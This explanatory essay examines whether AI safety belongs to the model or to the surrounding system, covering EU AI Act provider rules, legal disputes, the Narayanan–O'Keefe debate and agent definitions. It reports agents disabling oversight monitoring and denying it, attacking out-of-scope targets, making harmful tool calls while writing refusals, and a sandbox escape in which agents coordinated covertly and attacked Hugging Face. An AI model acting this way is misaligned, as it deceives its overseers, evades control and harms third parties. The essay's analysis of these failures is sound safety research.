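AISI's figure of 29.2% is an estimate of *a* under test conditions. Suppose that one session in 10,000 resembles the task and the classifiers miss 5% of attacks. Then *r* is about 1.5 per million sessions. If one session in 100 resembles the task and the classifiers miss half of attacks, *r* is about 1,460 per million. These values are invented, but they show that the same test result is compatible with very different rates in public use. The formula is also a simplification, because an agent may try another route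 after a classifier blocks it.

The comparison between models is more reliable because all three faced the same kind of test, but it does not show that Astra behaves worse than Sol in general. In OpenAI's simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI was judging its own product, and it acknowledges that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Still, both results could be right, because Astra may be more likely than Sol to overstep in a hacking exercise but less likely to do so in everyday programming.

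Missing safeguards matter less when the aim is to find out what a model can do at all. In December 2026 AISI reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a hardened simulated company network. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI used versions without the public models' guardrails. The result shows that the parameters are sufficient for the attack under those conditions, but not what a member of the public could get the product to do.

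Some conditions made the task easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, that one Windows security feature was off, and that a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results.

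### Who counts as the provider

Article 16 of the EU's AI Act lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. Article 53 does the same for providers of general-purpose models. A company that offers both a model and a high-risk product built on it has both sets of duties.

A company can also become a provider by modifying someone else's system or model. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on a provider's duties. For models, Sun and colleagues have to infer a similar rule from two provisions. Under Recital 97, modifying or fine-tuning a model can create a new one, and under Article 3(3), whoever develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market is its provider. Because "AI model" is not defined, it is unclear which changes create a new model.

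The Commission's threshold, a third of the original training compute, is hard to reach. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a network with 100 billion parameters. Another company would have to use 10²⁵ more to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning the network on a billion word fragments of the company's own text would use about 6 × 10²⁰, or 0.006% of that amount, and writing a new system prompt would use none.

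Holtman and Chin (2025), whom Sun and colleagues cite, warn that some modified models may therefore escape regulation. The duties on systems partly fill this gap, but the heaviest apply only to high-risk uses, so a companion chatbot may be exempt from them even if its operator has completely changed its behaviour.

Sun and colleagues' definitions simplify some cases. A firm that connects a retrieval database to another company's language model has built a system. The firm is responsible for how the whole product behaves, even if the model passed rigorous safety tests beforehand. A developer that sells its model together with filters remains a model provider, whatever it calls the package.

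Chin and Holtman have also proposed that the provider of a new model state in its documentation exactly where the model ends. Customers and regulators would then know what the provider's tests covered. But the provider could choose a convenient boundary, so somebody would still have to check it.

### AlienChat, ChatGPT in Italy and Clearview

An order from a court or regulator can fix a problem only if the person who receives it can change the part that caused the problem. Sun and colleagues discuss three disputes in which it was uncertain whether the recipient could do so.

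In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and charged users a subscription. They argued that the model already had the ability to write sexual content and that their app merely exposed it. The prosecution pointed to how the developers had changed the system prompt, set the safety constraints and designed the interaction. The court agreed that these choices had led the model to produce explicit content at scale.

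Both sides could have been right about the facts. The app could produce the content only if the parameters could generate it, but the same parameters might have generated very little of it with another prompt. One could test the effect of the developers' changes by sending the model the same user messages with and without those changes and comparing how often explicit replies appear. A large difference would support the court's reasoning. The remedy applied to the people who controlled the prompt and the settings, but it did not change the model, which another developer could configure in the same way. The developers had appealed by January 2026, so the case may not be over.

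On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary limitation on ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting and processing the personal data used to train the underlying algorithms, and that the service had no age check for children. An age check is a system component that a company can add without changing the model's weights, whereas the effects of training data are spread through the model's parameters. About four weeks later OpenAI restored the service in Italy, with clearer information and more rights for users and non-users.

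These changes improved how OpenAI handled people's data from then on, but the company did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data from earlier training. Sun and colleagues also report a later fine of €15 million, which did not change the model's weights. The response to the complaint about training therefore apparently changed only the service. To go further, OpenAI could have retrained the model without the disputed data, which is expensive, or filtered personal details from its replies, which would have left the weights unchanged. OpenAI could consider both options because it controlled the model and the service. If a retailer that rented the model had received the same order, it could have switched off its chatbot but could not have changed how someone else had trained the model.

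Clearview AI, an American company, sells facial recognition. It collected photographs from public websites and social media, and by 2024 its database contained more than 50 billion facial images. A trained network converts each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. To identify a stranger, the software computes the embedding of a new photograph and finds the closest embeddings in the database. Clearview argued that the algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the data.

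By Sun and colleagues' definitions, Clearview was right that the network and the database are separate. The database belongs to the system because the embeddings it stores are outputs of the network, not trained parameters. But the separation does not make the product harmless, because identifying people requires both the network and the database.

In the United States, a settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union treated the database and the algorithm separately. It barred Clearview from giving database access to most private organisations, and to any organisation in Illinois for five years. Clearview could still sell the algorithm without the database elsewhere in the country. Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia instead held that the embeddings were biometric data about identifiable people, and Clearview is not allowed to operate there.

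The settlement restricted use of the database, which was the right component to restrict if the complaint is that strangers can identify anyone from a snapshot. The restriction applied only to some customers, since public bodies outside Illinois could still use the database. A buyer of the algorithm could also build a new database from its own photographs. The settlement did not address the complaint that Clearview trained the network on people's pictures without their consent, because Clearview could keep selling the resulting parameters.

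## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the system

A developer who wants to prevent harm can retrain the model, change the system around it, or rely on defences that other people run, such as spam filters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that companies, researchers and policymakers expect far too much of the model.

### The argument from missing context

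Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most outputs are harmful only in some contexts, and that the model often has no information about the context because a person with bad intentions can leave it out of the prompt. A model therefore cannot reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones, however well its developer trains it. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model.

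Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is close and that she must open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives, and nothing in the text itself is malicious. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including ordinary marketing.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biological weapons. In their view, information on creating pathogens was already on the internet, and the hard steps were obtaining materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general. Disinformation does not require false statements. They cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could ask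 an accurate model to summarise real news stories and then add the misleading context himself.

A simple calculation makes the reasoning more exact. Let w be the share of people sending a certain request who intend harm, H the average harm from helping one of them, and B the average benefit from helping anyone else. A model that receives only the request has to treat all senders alike. Refusing is better than helping only if

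wH > (1 − w)B

Suppose that one in 1,000 requests for an urgent work email comes from a fraudster, and that H is 100 times B. The expected harm per request is then 0.1B and the expected benefit about 1B, so the model should write the email, even though it will help every fraudster who asks. Now suppose the provider can tell from its records that half of the accounts with a certain pattern of use belong to fraudsters. For those accounts, the expected harm per request is 50B and the expected benefit 0.5B, so the provider should block them.

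Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring technically far easier than building safety into the model. An analyst can judge an account on hundreds of queries, and the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some users. A developer could instead give the model access to a user's files and messages, but this would breach the basic computer security principle that no component should have access to more data than its task requires.

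They would place other defences where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a language model wrote the text. They also want to change the purpose of red teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Since someone can misuse any model, they would use red teaming to give defenders early warning of what attackers can do. They would have outsiders lead it, because a developer has little reason to build a powerful hacking tool that it cannot prevent others from building.

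The essay allows some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It originally also listed sexual images of adults made without their consent, but the authors withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all nude images, because this burdens honest users much less than refusing all emails would (B is small in the formula).

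### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He agreed with some of the essay but argued that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment. He wrote that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

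The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that red teaming and aligning models are not useless. Their argument shows that changing the model is often insufficient, but not how much it helps. Similarly, whether a dose of a painkiller is dangerous depends on the patient, but a manufacturer can still reduce poisonings by making weaker tablets.

Changing the model works best when the fault or danger is largely the same in every context, as with wrong answers about elections. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that studying models makes sense in this case, and mention an investigation that found high rates of incorrect answers in most of the models tested. Correcting such errors in the weights improves every product that uses the model, while adding a filter improves only the product that contains it.

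The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two broad ways to change a model. Developers can limit its capabilities, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, or train it to refuse harmful requests. Limits on capability fail if someone later supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, so a jailbreak may still extract it.

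### Three cases

The argument from missing context is strongest when the harm depends on who is asking. A question about how human antibodies recognise a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to make the virus harder to recognise. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says that refusing whenever there is doubt is safer but could affect clinicians and frustrate students and educators. An attacker can also split a forbidden question into several ordinary ones, and to prevent this a model would have to refuse to answer each of them for everybody.

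A safeguard outside the model does better than the model itself only if it uses information the model lacks, such as a verified identity or the history of an account. A filter that reads only the same question has the same w, so the same choice arises. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe discusses one outer safeguard, in which a provider passes questions about hacking to a weaker model. He warns that such measures also affect startups and independent researchers working on behalf of defenders.

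Context matters much less when a capability is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Suppose that only one in a million people who request complete instructions for a pandemic virus would use them, but that the harm from one misuse (H) is ten million times the benefit of one legitimate use (B). The expected harm of answering is then about ten times the expected benefit, so the model should refuse everyone and does not need to know who is asking. O'Keefe's position fits this case better. Few requests are like this, however, because most questions that would help someone build a weapon also have legitimate uses.

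Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that H is lower than it seems, because written instructions are the easy part. Their argument was about the models of early 2024, and it weakens as models get better at helping with the laboratory work. SecureBio is concerned about in-depth guidance as well as access to information.

Even when the danger comes from a model's parameters, the best safeguard may not involve changing them. According to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not intend to release the model to the public. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair such flaws first. It restricted access because of what the model could do, but the restriction did not change the model's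 parameters.

A provider can't rely on filters and monitoring to make an openly released model safe, because anyone can run the weights without them. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a safeguard on an open model therefore has to be in the weights.

Safeguards in the weights are also fragile. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer undid existing protections. The paper tested removing text on dual-use biology before pre-training, so that there would be no hidden knowledge to recover. The resulting models resisted attempts to retrain them for harmful purposes, and their general performance did not suffer. But a user can still supply the missing knowledge, for example by attaching a search tool.

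This case therefore supports O'Keefe in that the model is the only place where the developer can still put a safeguard, but it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor in that defences that do not depend on the developer remain. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer's sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen, whichever model the customer used. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* accepts that much better screening could reduce the risk, but objects that such defences are not yet in place.

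Narayanan and Kapoor would assess the risk of releasing a model by how much it adds to the risk from models and tools that people already have. In 2024 they judged this additional risk low for open models that find software flaws automatically, and substantial for models that make intimate images of people without their consent. The judgement about software flaws needs revisiting after Mythos Preview, because an open model with similar abilities would add much more to what attackers can do than the open models of 2024 did.

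### Misuse and misaligned behaviour

All three cases involve a person who wants to do harm. In misaligned behaviour, the harmful tendency belongs to the AI, and the user may have asked for something innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to other failures.

Missing context is a poor explanation for some misaligned behaviour. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked targets even though the revised instructions in its prompt placed them out of scope. Training might reduce this tendency in every product that uses the model, though external limits such as a sealed network could also contain it.

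Researchers disagree about how far such outer limits can substitute for alignment. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, analyses misuse and misalignment as separate risks. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique from the AI Futures Project, disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough. The answer depends largely on whether people can build limits that constrain an AI far more capable than they are.

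The distinction also affects how well a safeguard works. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that policymakers should treat Mythos as a loss-of-control risk as well as a misuse risk. Anthropic's list of approved organisations keeps out criminals, but it cannot prevent the model from misbehaving while an approved organisation uses it.

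Tests for misaligned behaviour also raise the question of whether safety belongs to the model or to the system. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave language models acting as agents a strong goal, such as improving the mental health of social media users. Some prompts added that nothing else mattered. The agent then found that its developers had a conflicting goal and were monitoring it. In some runs it disabled the monitoring, pursued its original goal, and later denied knowing how the monitoring had been turned off.

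Critics objected that the model deceived people only because the prompt pushed it to. But a language model does nothing without a prompt, and no company deploys one without a configuration of some kind. If S is the set of systems that someone could build from a model, the test shows that at least one member of S deceives its overseers. Developers reason in the same way about capabilities. They search for the prompts and settings that produce the best benchmark result, so the published score is roughly

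max φ(s), for s in S

where φ(s) is the score of system s. Anyone who accepts that score as evidence of what the model can do should also accept Apollo's result as evidence of what a system built on it might do.

The result matters more for real products if the test resembles something people would deploy. An operator could easily write "achieve this goal at all costs" without expecting deception, but few products put an agent in conflict with its developers and also let it switch off their monitoring. The denials are weaker evidence than the sabotage because the model may have had no record of why it disabled the monitoring. With some OpenAI models of the time, the software reportedly deleted the private reasoning after each answer.

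### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers faced a version of this dispute long before language models. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it, and "upstream" for AI developers' work on general-purpose models. The upstream work mostly concerns capabilities and isn't aimed at a particular application.

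Downstream analysis starts from a hazard, a situation that could cause harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. Engineers trace the hazard back to faults that could produce it, such as a sticking valve, and add safeguards so that no single fault can cause it. Which safeguards they need depends on where the system is used. A humanoid robot in a care home may have to limit the force with which it touches frail people, while in a factory the most important safeguard may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

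Upstream analysis starts from what a model can do. Developers test it on benchmarks, attack it through red teaming, and retrain it or add safeguards when they find a problem. McDermid and colleagues doubt that such tests can establish risk by themselves, because the same capability can have harmless or harmful uses. An AI that can acquire computers and run copies of itself, for example, might use them to search for signs of cancer, produce pictures of cats or do serious harm.

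Car engineers have tried something similar with a "safety element out of context", a part they analyse before they know which vehicle will contain it. One member of the York team advised on an electric motor of this kind. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, use a single one on the rear axle, or combine the two arrangements. Covering every possibility was more complicated than analysing one actual design, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

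The distinction between upstream and downstream safeguards differs from the one between model and system. A developer's input filter is part of a system, but McDermid and colleagues class it as an upstream safeguard because the developer can add it without knowing the application. Like the model, the filter lacks context, which is another reason moving a safeguard outside the model may not be enough.

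They also warn that safeguards can fail on the same requests. Suppose that a model complies with 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 1% of harmful requests succeed. If the same requests defeat both, 10% succeed. Such overlap is more likely when a developer makes the filter by fine-tuning the same model, or trains both on the same data.

McDermid and colleagues want developers' tests of a model to inform the safety analysis of products that use it. A developer might report that its model makes more errors when conditions differ from its training data. A carmaker using the model could then check whether the road signs in Germany differ enough from those in France to cause a dangerous manoeuvre. The full safety case, a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use, would contain separate arguments about the general-purpose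 model, its adaptation to the task and the complete system.

This division of work needs safety expertise both where models are built and where they are used. *The factory gate fallacy*, a 2026 forum post, rejects the idea that people who know how to make AI safe should mostly work at the few laboratories that build the leading models. A laboratory can test a model's general tendencies, but it cannot inspect every hospital or factory that connects the model to its own equipment.

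### Where developers and critics put safeguards in 2026

The leading laboratories now combine safeguards in the model with safeguards around it, as OpenAI does for Astra. SiliconANGLE reports that when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it said it needed better safeguards to "detect and block" the model's outputs. The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards into model-level, system-level and societal-level measures. The societal level includes defences that governments and other organisations run and that developers can support with information and tools.

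Some critics would give the model a smaller role in deciding what an AI may do. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* applies a standard from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The study set three conditions for trusting a component that decides whether a computer should allow an action. Nobody should be able to tamper with the component, every action should have to pass through it, and it should be small enough for people to verify completely. A large language model meets none of these. A short program that caps refunds at 50 euros could meet all three, but it could not judge whether a refund of 40 euros is fair.

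Narayanan and Kapoor still favour defences outside the model. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they oppose extraordinary government measures such as restrictions on what companies may release. They would strengthen society's resilience instead, but acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

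## What makes a system an agent, and how agents are overseen

A filter that checks one request and one answer can work well for a chatbot. An agent takes a series of steps, and each step after the first can depend on the results of earlier ones. A harmless request may lead to a harmful thirtieth step, so people who oversee an agent have to monitor the whole series.

### The loop

Suppose a customer tells the retailer's refund assistant that a parcel never arrived. The scaffold gives the network an input that contains the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools and the customer's message. The network outputs a command to look up the order. The scaffold recognises the command, runs it and adds the result to the input, for example that a neighbour signed for the parcel on Friday. The network then processes this longer input and outputs either another command or a reply to the customer.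 In symbols, each step is

yₜ = f(xₜ; θ)

rₜ = E(yₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + yₜ + rₜ

Here xₜ is the input at step t, yₜ is the network's output, E is what happens when the scaffold executes that output, and rₜ is the result. The plus signs join pieces of text. The parameters θ stay the same during a task, so apart from chance in the choice of word fragments, anything that changes what the agent does must enter through x.

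Mistakes enter the input the same way. If the lookup returns another customer's order, the wrong address stays there and can affect every later step. Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. But an agent can correct some errors when a later result exposes them.

The loop ends when the network outputs a final reply, when a limit on steps, time or cost runs out, or when a person interrupts it. An operator can also instruct the agent to quit if a task looks unsafe. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) found that explicit instructions to quit raised safety scores by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Such an instruction is easy to add, but the model that has to decide when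 to quit is the same one that may be making the mistake.

Memory, tools and permissions each change a different part of the loop. Memory adds stored information to x, so the assistant can consider that this customer has reported three lost parcels this year. Tools extend what E can do, from looking up an order to paying out money. Permissions limit which commands the scaffold or a connected service will carry out. A line in the system prompt that forbids large refunds is not a permission in this sense, because the network can still output the command, which the payment service then has to reject.

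### What the definitions require

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science. Russell and Norvig's is the broadest, since it requires only perception and action. Franklin and Graesser (1997) require an agent to act over time in pursuit of its own agenda and to affect what it later senses. Wooldridge (1999) requires autonomous action that meets the system's design objectives. The last two definitions differ over whether the purpose must be the system's own. The refund assistant meets Wooldridge's definition, but meets Franklin and Graesser's only if it has its own agenda, which is disputed.

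The four recent definitions reflect the systems each group was building or studying. Park and colleagues (2023) describe "generative agents", simulated characters that behave believably like people, waking up, cooking breakfast and going to work. Huang and colleagues (2024) require an agent to perceive, plan and act to accomplish specific tasks. Masterman and colleagues (2024) restrict the term to systems powered by language models, which excludes the Go program AlphaGo. Shavit and colleagues (2023) require actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. This last condition comes closest to the idea of a system choosing its own sequence of actions, and it excludes a program that follows a script.

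Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look at four properties that the definitions share to varying degrees, and they grade each property. They do not require an agent to have mental states like a person's. They point out that a robot can cross a room without having human-like beliefs about it.

### Four dimensions

Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their scale for it from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. Goal complexity is how difficult a goal the agent can pursue, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. The "principal" in the table is the person or group that directs the agent.

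| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
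| 3 | Does most tasks; the principal provides input on critical decisions | A complex goal, broken into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the exceptions | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

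An agent's efficacy depends on what it can do in its environment and how much that environment matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the two in a matrix. In a "mediated" environment, the agent affects the real world only through people who interpret its output or act on it.

| Impact | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
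| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

One measure of impact they mention is "empowerment", which rates from 0 to 1 how much an agent's actions can influence what it will sense later. They class values below 0.33 as constrained and values of 0.67 or more as comprehensive.

The matrix has no clear place for the refund assistant. The assistant pays out real money without a human intermediary, so its environment is not mediated, but it does not handle physical objects either. An agent that deletes files or breaks into a server is just as hard to place. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility might be worth adding. All three matter for software agents, because an agent can send a thousand wrong payments before anyone checks.

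Each dimension affects a different part of oversight. Periodic review may be enough for an agent at autonomy level 1, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Greater efficacy calls for stronger safety measures. Goal complexity affects whether people can check the agent's work. A reviewer can compare a document summary with one written by a person, but a long plan with many trade-offs may require other AI tools to help evaluate it. Generality affects who should regulate the agent, since a narrow one may fit within the rules for a single industry. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned.

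### Four profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scales to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets level 3 for autonomy because it chooses its moves without supervision, but people start and end its games and deal with technical faults. Its one goal is to maximise the chance of winning, which takes a long sequence of moves. It gets level 1 for efficacy because it operates in a simulated game whose rules it cannot change. This grade is debatable, since AlphaGo has what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call complete mastery within the game. If mastery counted as comprehensive impact, its efficacy would be level 3 in the matrix.

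ChatGPT-3.5 writes answers by itself, but a person has to start each task and check the result. It affects the world through what people think and do after reading its replies. It can respond sensibly to complicated requests in several domains, but it can't reason well enough to break the most complex ones into subtasks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools can carry out long sequences of actions and coordinate several objectives. It gets a higher grade for efficacy than ChatGPT-3.5 because it can also send commands directly to other software. A Waymo car handles traffic without a driver, balances safety against speed and comfort, and has physical effects that may be irreversible. It gets level 4 for autonomy rather than 5 because people monitor it remotely and it may request their help in unusual situations. It gets only level 2 for generality because all its tasks are part of driving.

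The levels are ranks, so adding them up would not meaningfully measure how agentic a system is. A profile applies to a particular configuration of a system, so Claude's efficacy, for example, would be lower without its tools.

### A thermostat, a workflow and a chatbot

A thermostat meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent, but it does not choose a sequence of actions, because its designer has fixed the response to every temperature. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, likewise classifies fixed-rule controllers as automated rather than autonomous. A device that planned the week's heating from weather forecasts and electricity prices would more plausibly count as an agent.

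A system can be dangerous without being an agent. Tallam describes the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which followed fixed rules and relied on a single sensor. When the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software pushed it down, and could do so repeatedly. Pilots lacked proper training on the software and needed excessive force to override it. Two aircraft crashed, killing people on board. A review might have revealed the danger by asking what the software controlled and whether pilots could override it, but not by asking whether it was an agent.

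A retailer might use a workflow in which a language model classifies an email, extracts the order number and drafts a reply, always in that order. The retailer's programmer chose the sequence, so this is a system but not an agent, even if the last step sends the reply automatically. It becomes an agent if the model's output determines which step comes next and when to stop. This makes testing much harder, because the fixed workflow has one path, while a model that can choose among five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million.

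A user may also carry out a chatbot's advice, as when a technician copies commands from a chat window into a server, reports the results and asks what to do next. The loop is complete, but part of it runs through a person, who can refuse a command. The chatbot is therefore not an agent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would call its environment mediated. But if the technician pastes every command without reading it, the chatbot can have the same effects as an agent. The definition depends on who carries out the actions, not on how much protection that person provides.

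### The same model in conversation and in action

Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests and then test the refusals in conversation. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts to see whether these refusals carry over to tool use. Models sometimes refused an unsafe request in chat but made the corresponding tool call when they had the tools to do so. In the worst case, a model did this for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to how safely it used tools.

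A model can refuse a request in its text while acting on it through a tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested seven open-weight models and found that 33.6% of their harmful tool calls came with a written refusal. A supervisor who read only the text would think the agent had declined.

The effect also appears in models that process images. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that tools increased the rate of failed refusals by up to 68.7% on three safety benchmarks. This is a relative increase, so at most a failure rate of 20% would rise to about 34%. The paper suggests that the harmful request may get buried as tool results accumulate, or that the model may focus on describing those results instead of considering safety.

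Accumulation cannot fully explain the change, because *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of it was already present when a tool was available but no one had told the model to use it. The models still held substantial information about whether a request was harmful, but this information led to refusal less reliably. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker during tool use in four of the five models. Artificially strengthening the signal reversed only a minority of unsafe calls in four of them, so something else must also contribute.

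The choice of scaffold also matters. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models alone and inside scaffolds for scientific work. Most of the results below come from PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a request until it succeeds or runs out of attempts, but the GPT-6-Luna results come from direct requests.

| Model and scaffold | Explicit refusals, alone → in scaffold | Successful attacks, alone → in scaffold |
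|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in ChemToolAgent | 80% → 6% | 2% → 60% |
| GPT-5.5 in CACTUS | 80% → 8% | 2% → 60% |
| GPT-5.2 in CACTUS | 10% → 40% | 56% → 36% |
| GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent | 46% → 8.7% | 2.7% → 1.3% |

The same scaffold, CACTUS, made GPT-5.5 much less safe and GPT-5.2 somewhat safer, so no fixed correction can convert a chat result into an agent result. A further problem is that refusals fell sharply in the GPT-6-Luna row while successful attacks also became slightly rarer. This can happen because an answer that neither refuses nor helps counts as neither a refusal nor a successful attack. Each PAIR figure comes from a single run of 50 attacks, so small differences in those rows mean little, but a change from one success to 30 is too large to be chance.

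Other work shows that a scaffold can weaken or strengthen refusals. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared five models in eight configurations. Access to Wikipedia or the web lowered refusals to about the level of models with their refusal behaviour removed. Instructions to act safely reversed only part of this drop. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks when they ran as agents without a safety step. A scaffold that made the model consider safety in a separate step, and offered refusal as an action, raised refusals to over 90%. With this scaffold, GPT-4o still completed 93% of harmless tasks and GPT-5 completed 99%.

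Greater caution can also make an agent less useful. *SafeMind* (2025) tested GPT-4o in five existing scaffolds for agents that act in physical surroundings. ReAct, in which the model reasons before each action, was the safest of the five but wrongly refused many harmless tasks. The paper's own scaffold achieved an average safety rate 24.5% higher than ReAct's and completed 93.8% of tasks. Its designers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

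Some evidence suggests that safety training in conversation carries over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* found that training models to refuse in plain text also reduced their unsafe tool calls, at least in models that could still use tools for harmless tasks. But the link between refusing in conversation and avoiding unsafe actions is stronger in some models than in others, so a developer who wants to know how an agent behaves has to test the model in the scaffold that customers will use.

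### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR argues that inquiries into such incidents should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Separating these facts makes it easier to judge what can be learned from the incident about the models and about the test.

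About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and METR attributes the remaining 5% or so to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI's reviewers later found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting round obstacles by probing the surrounding computers, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. METR could not run new tests on the research model because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use, so it is uncertain how often the model would behave this way elsewhere.

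The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an AI can attack software through a specified flaw. No model that OpenAI tested had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some are probably impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also gave some agents far more computation than customers can buy, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the discussion.

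OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. After the incident, it tested how the software around the model affected the model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the scaffold and system prompt from OpenAI's product Codex could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its earlier level. This suggests that the surrounding system made a very large difference, but OpenAI was assessing its own product and has not shown that the reduction holds for other tasks.

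OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found an improvised message board in a shared store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face and gained access to production systems and some private data. In their written reasoning, agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but cited helping the group as a reason to take part.

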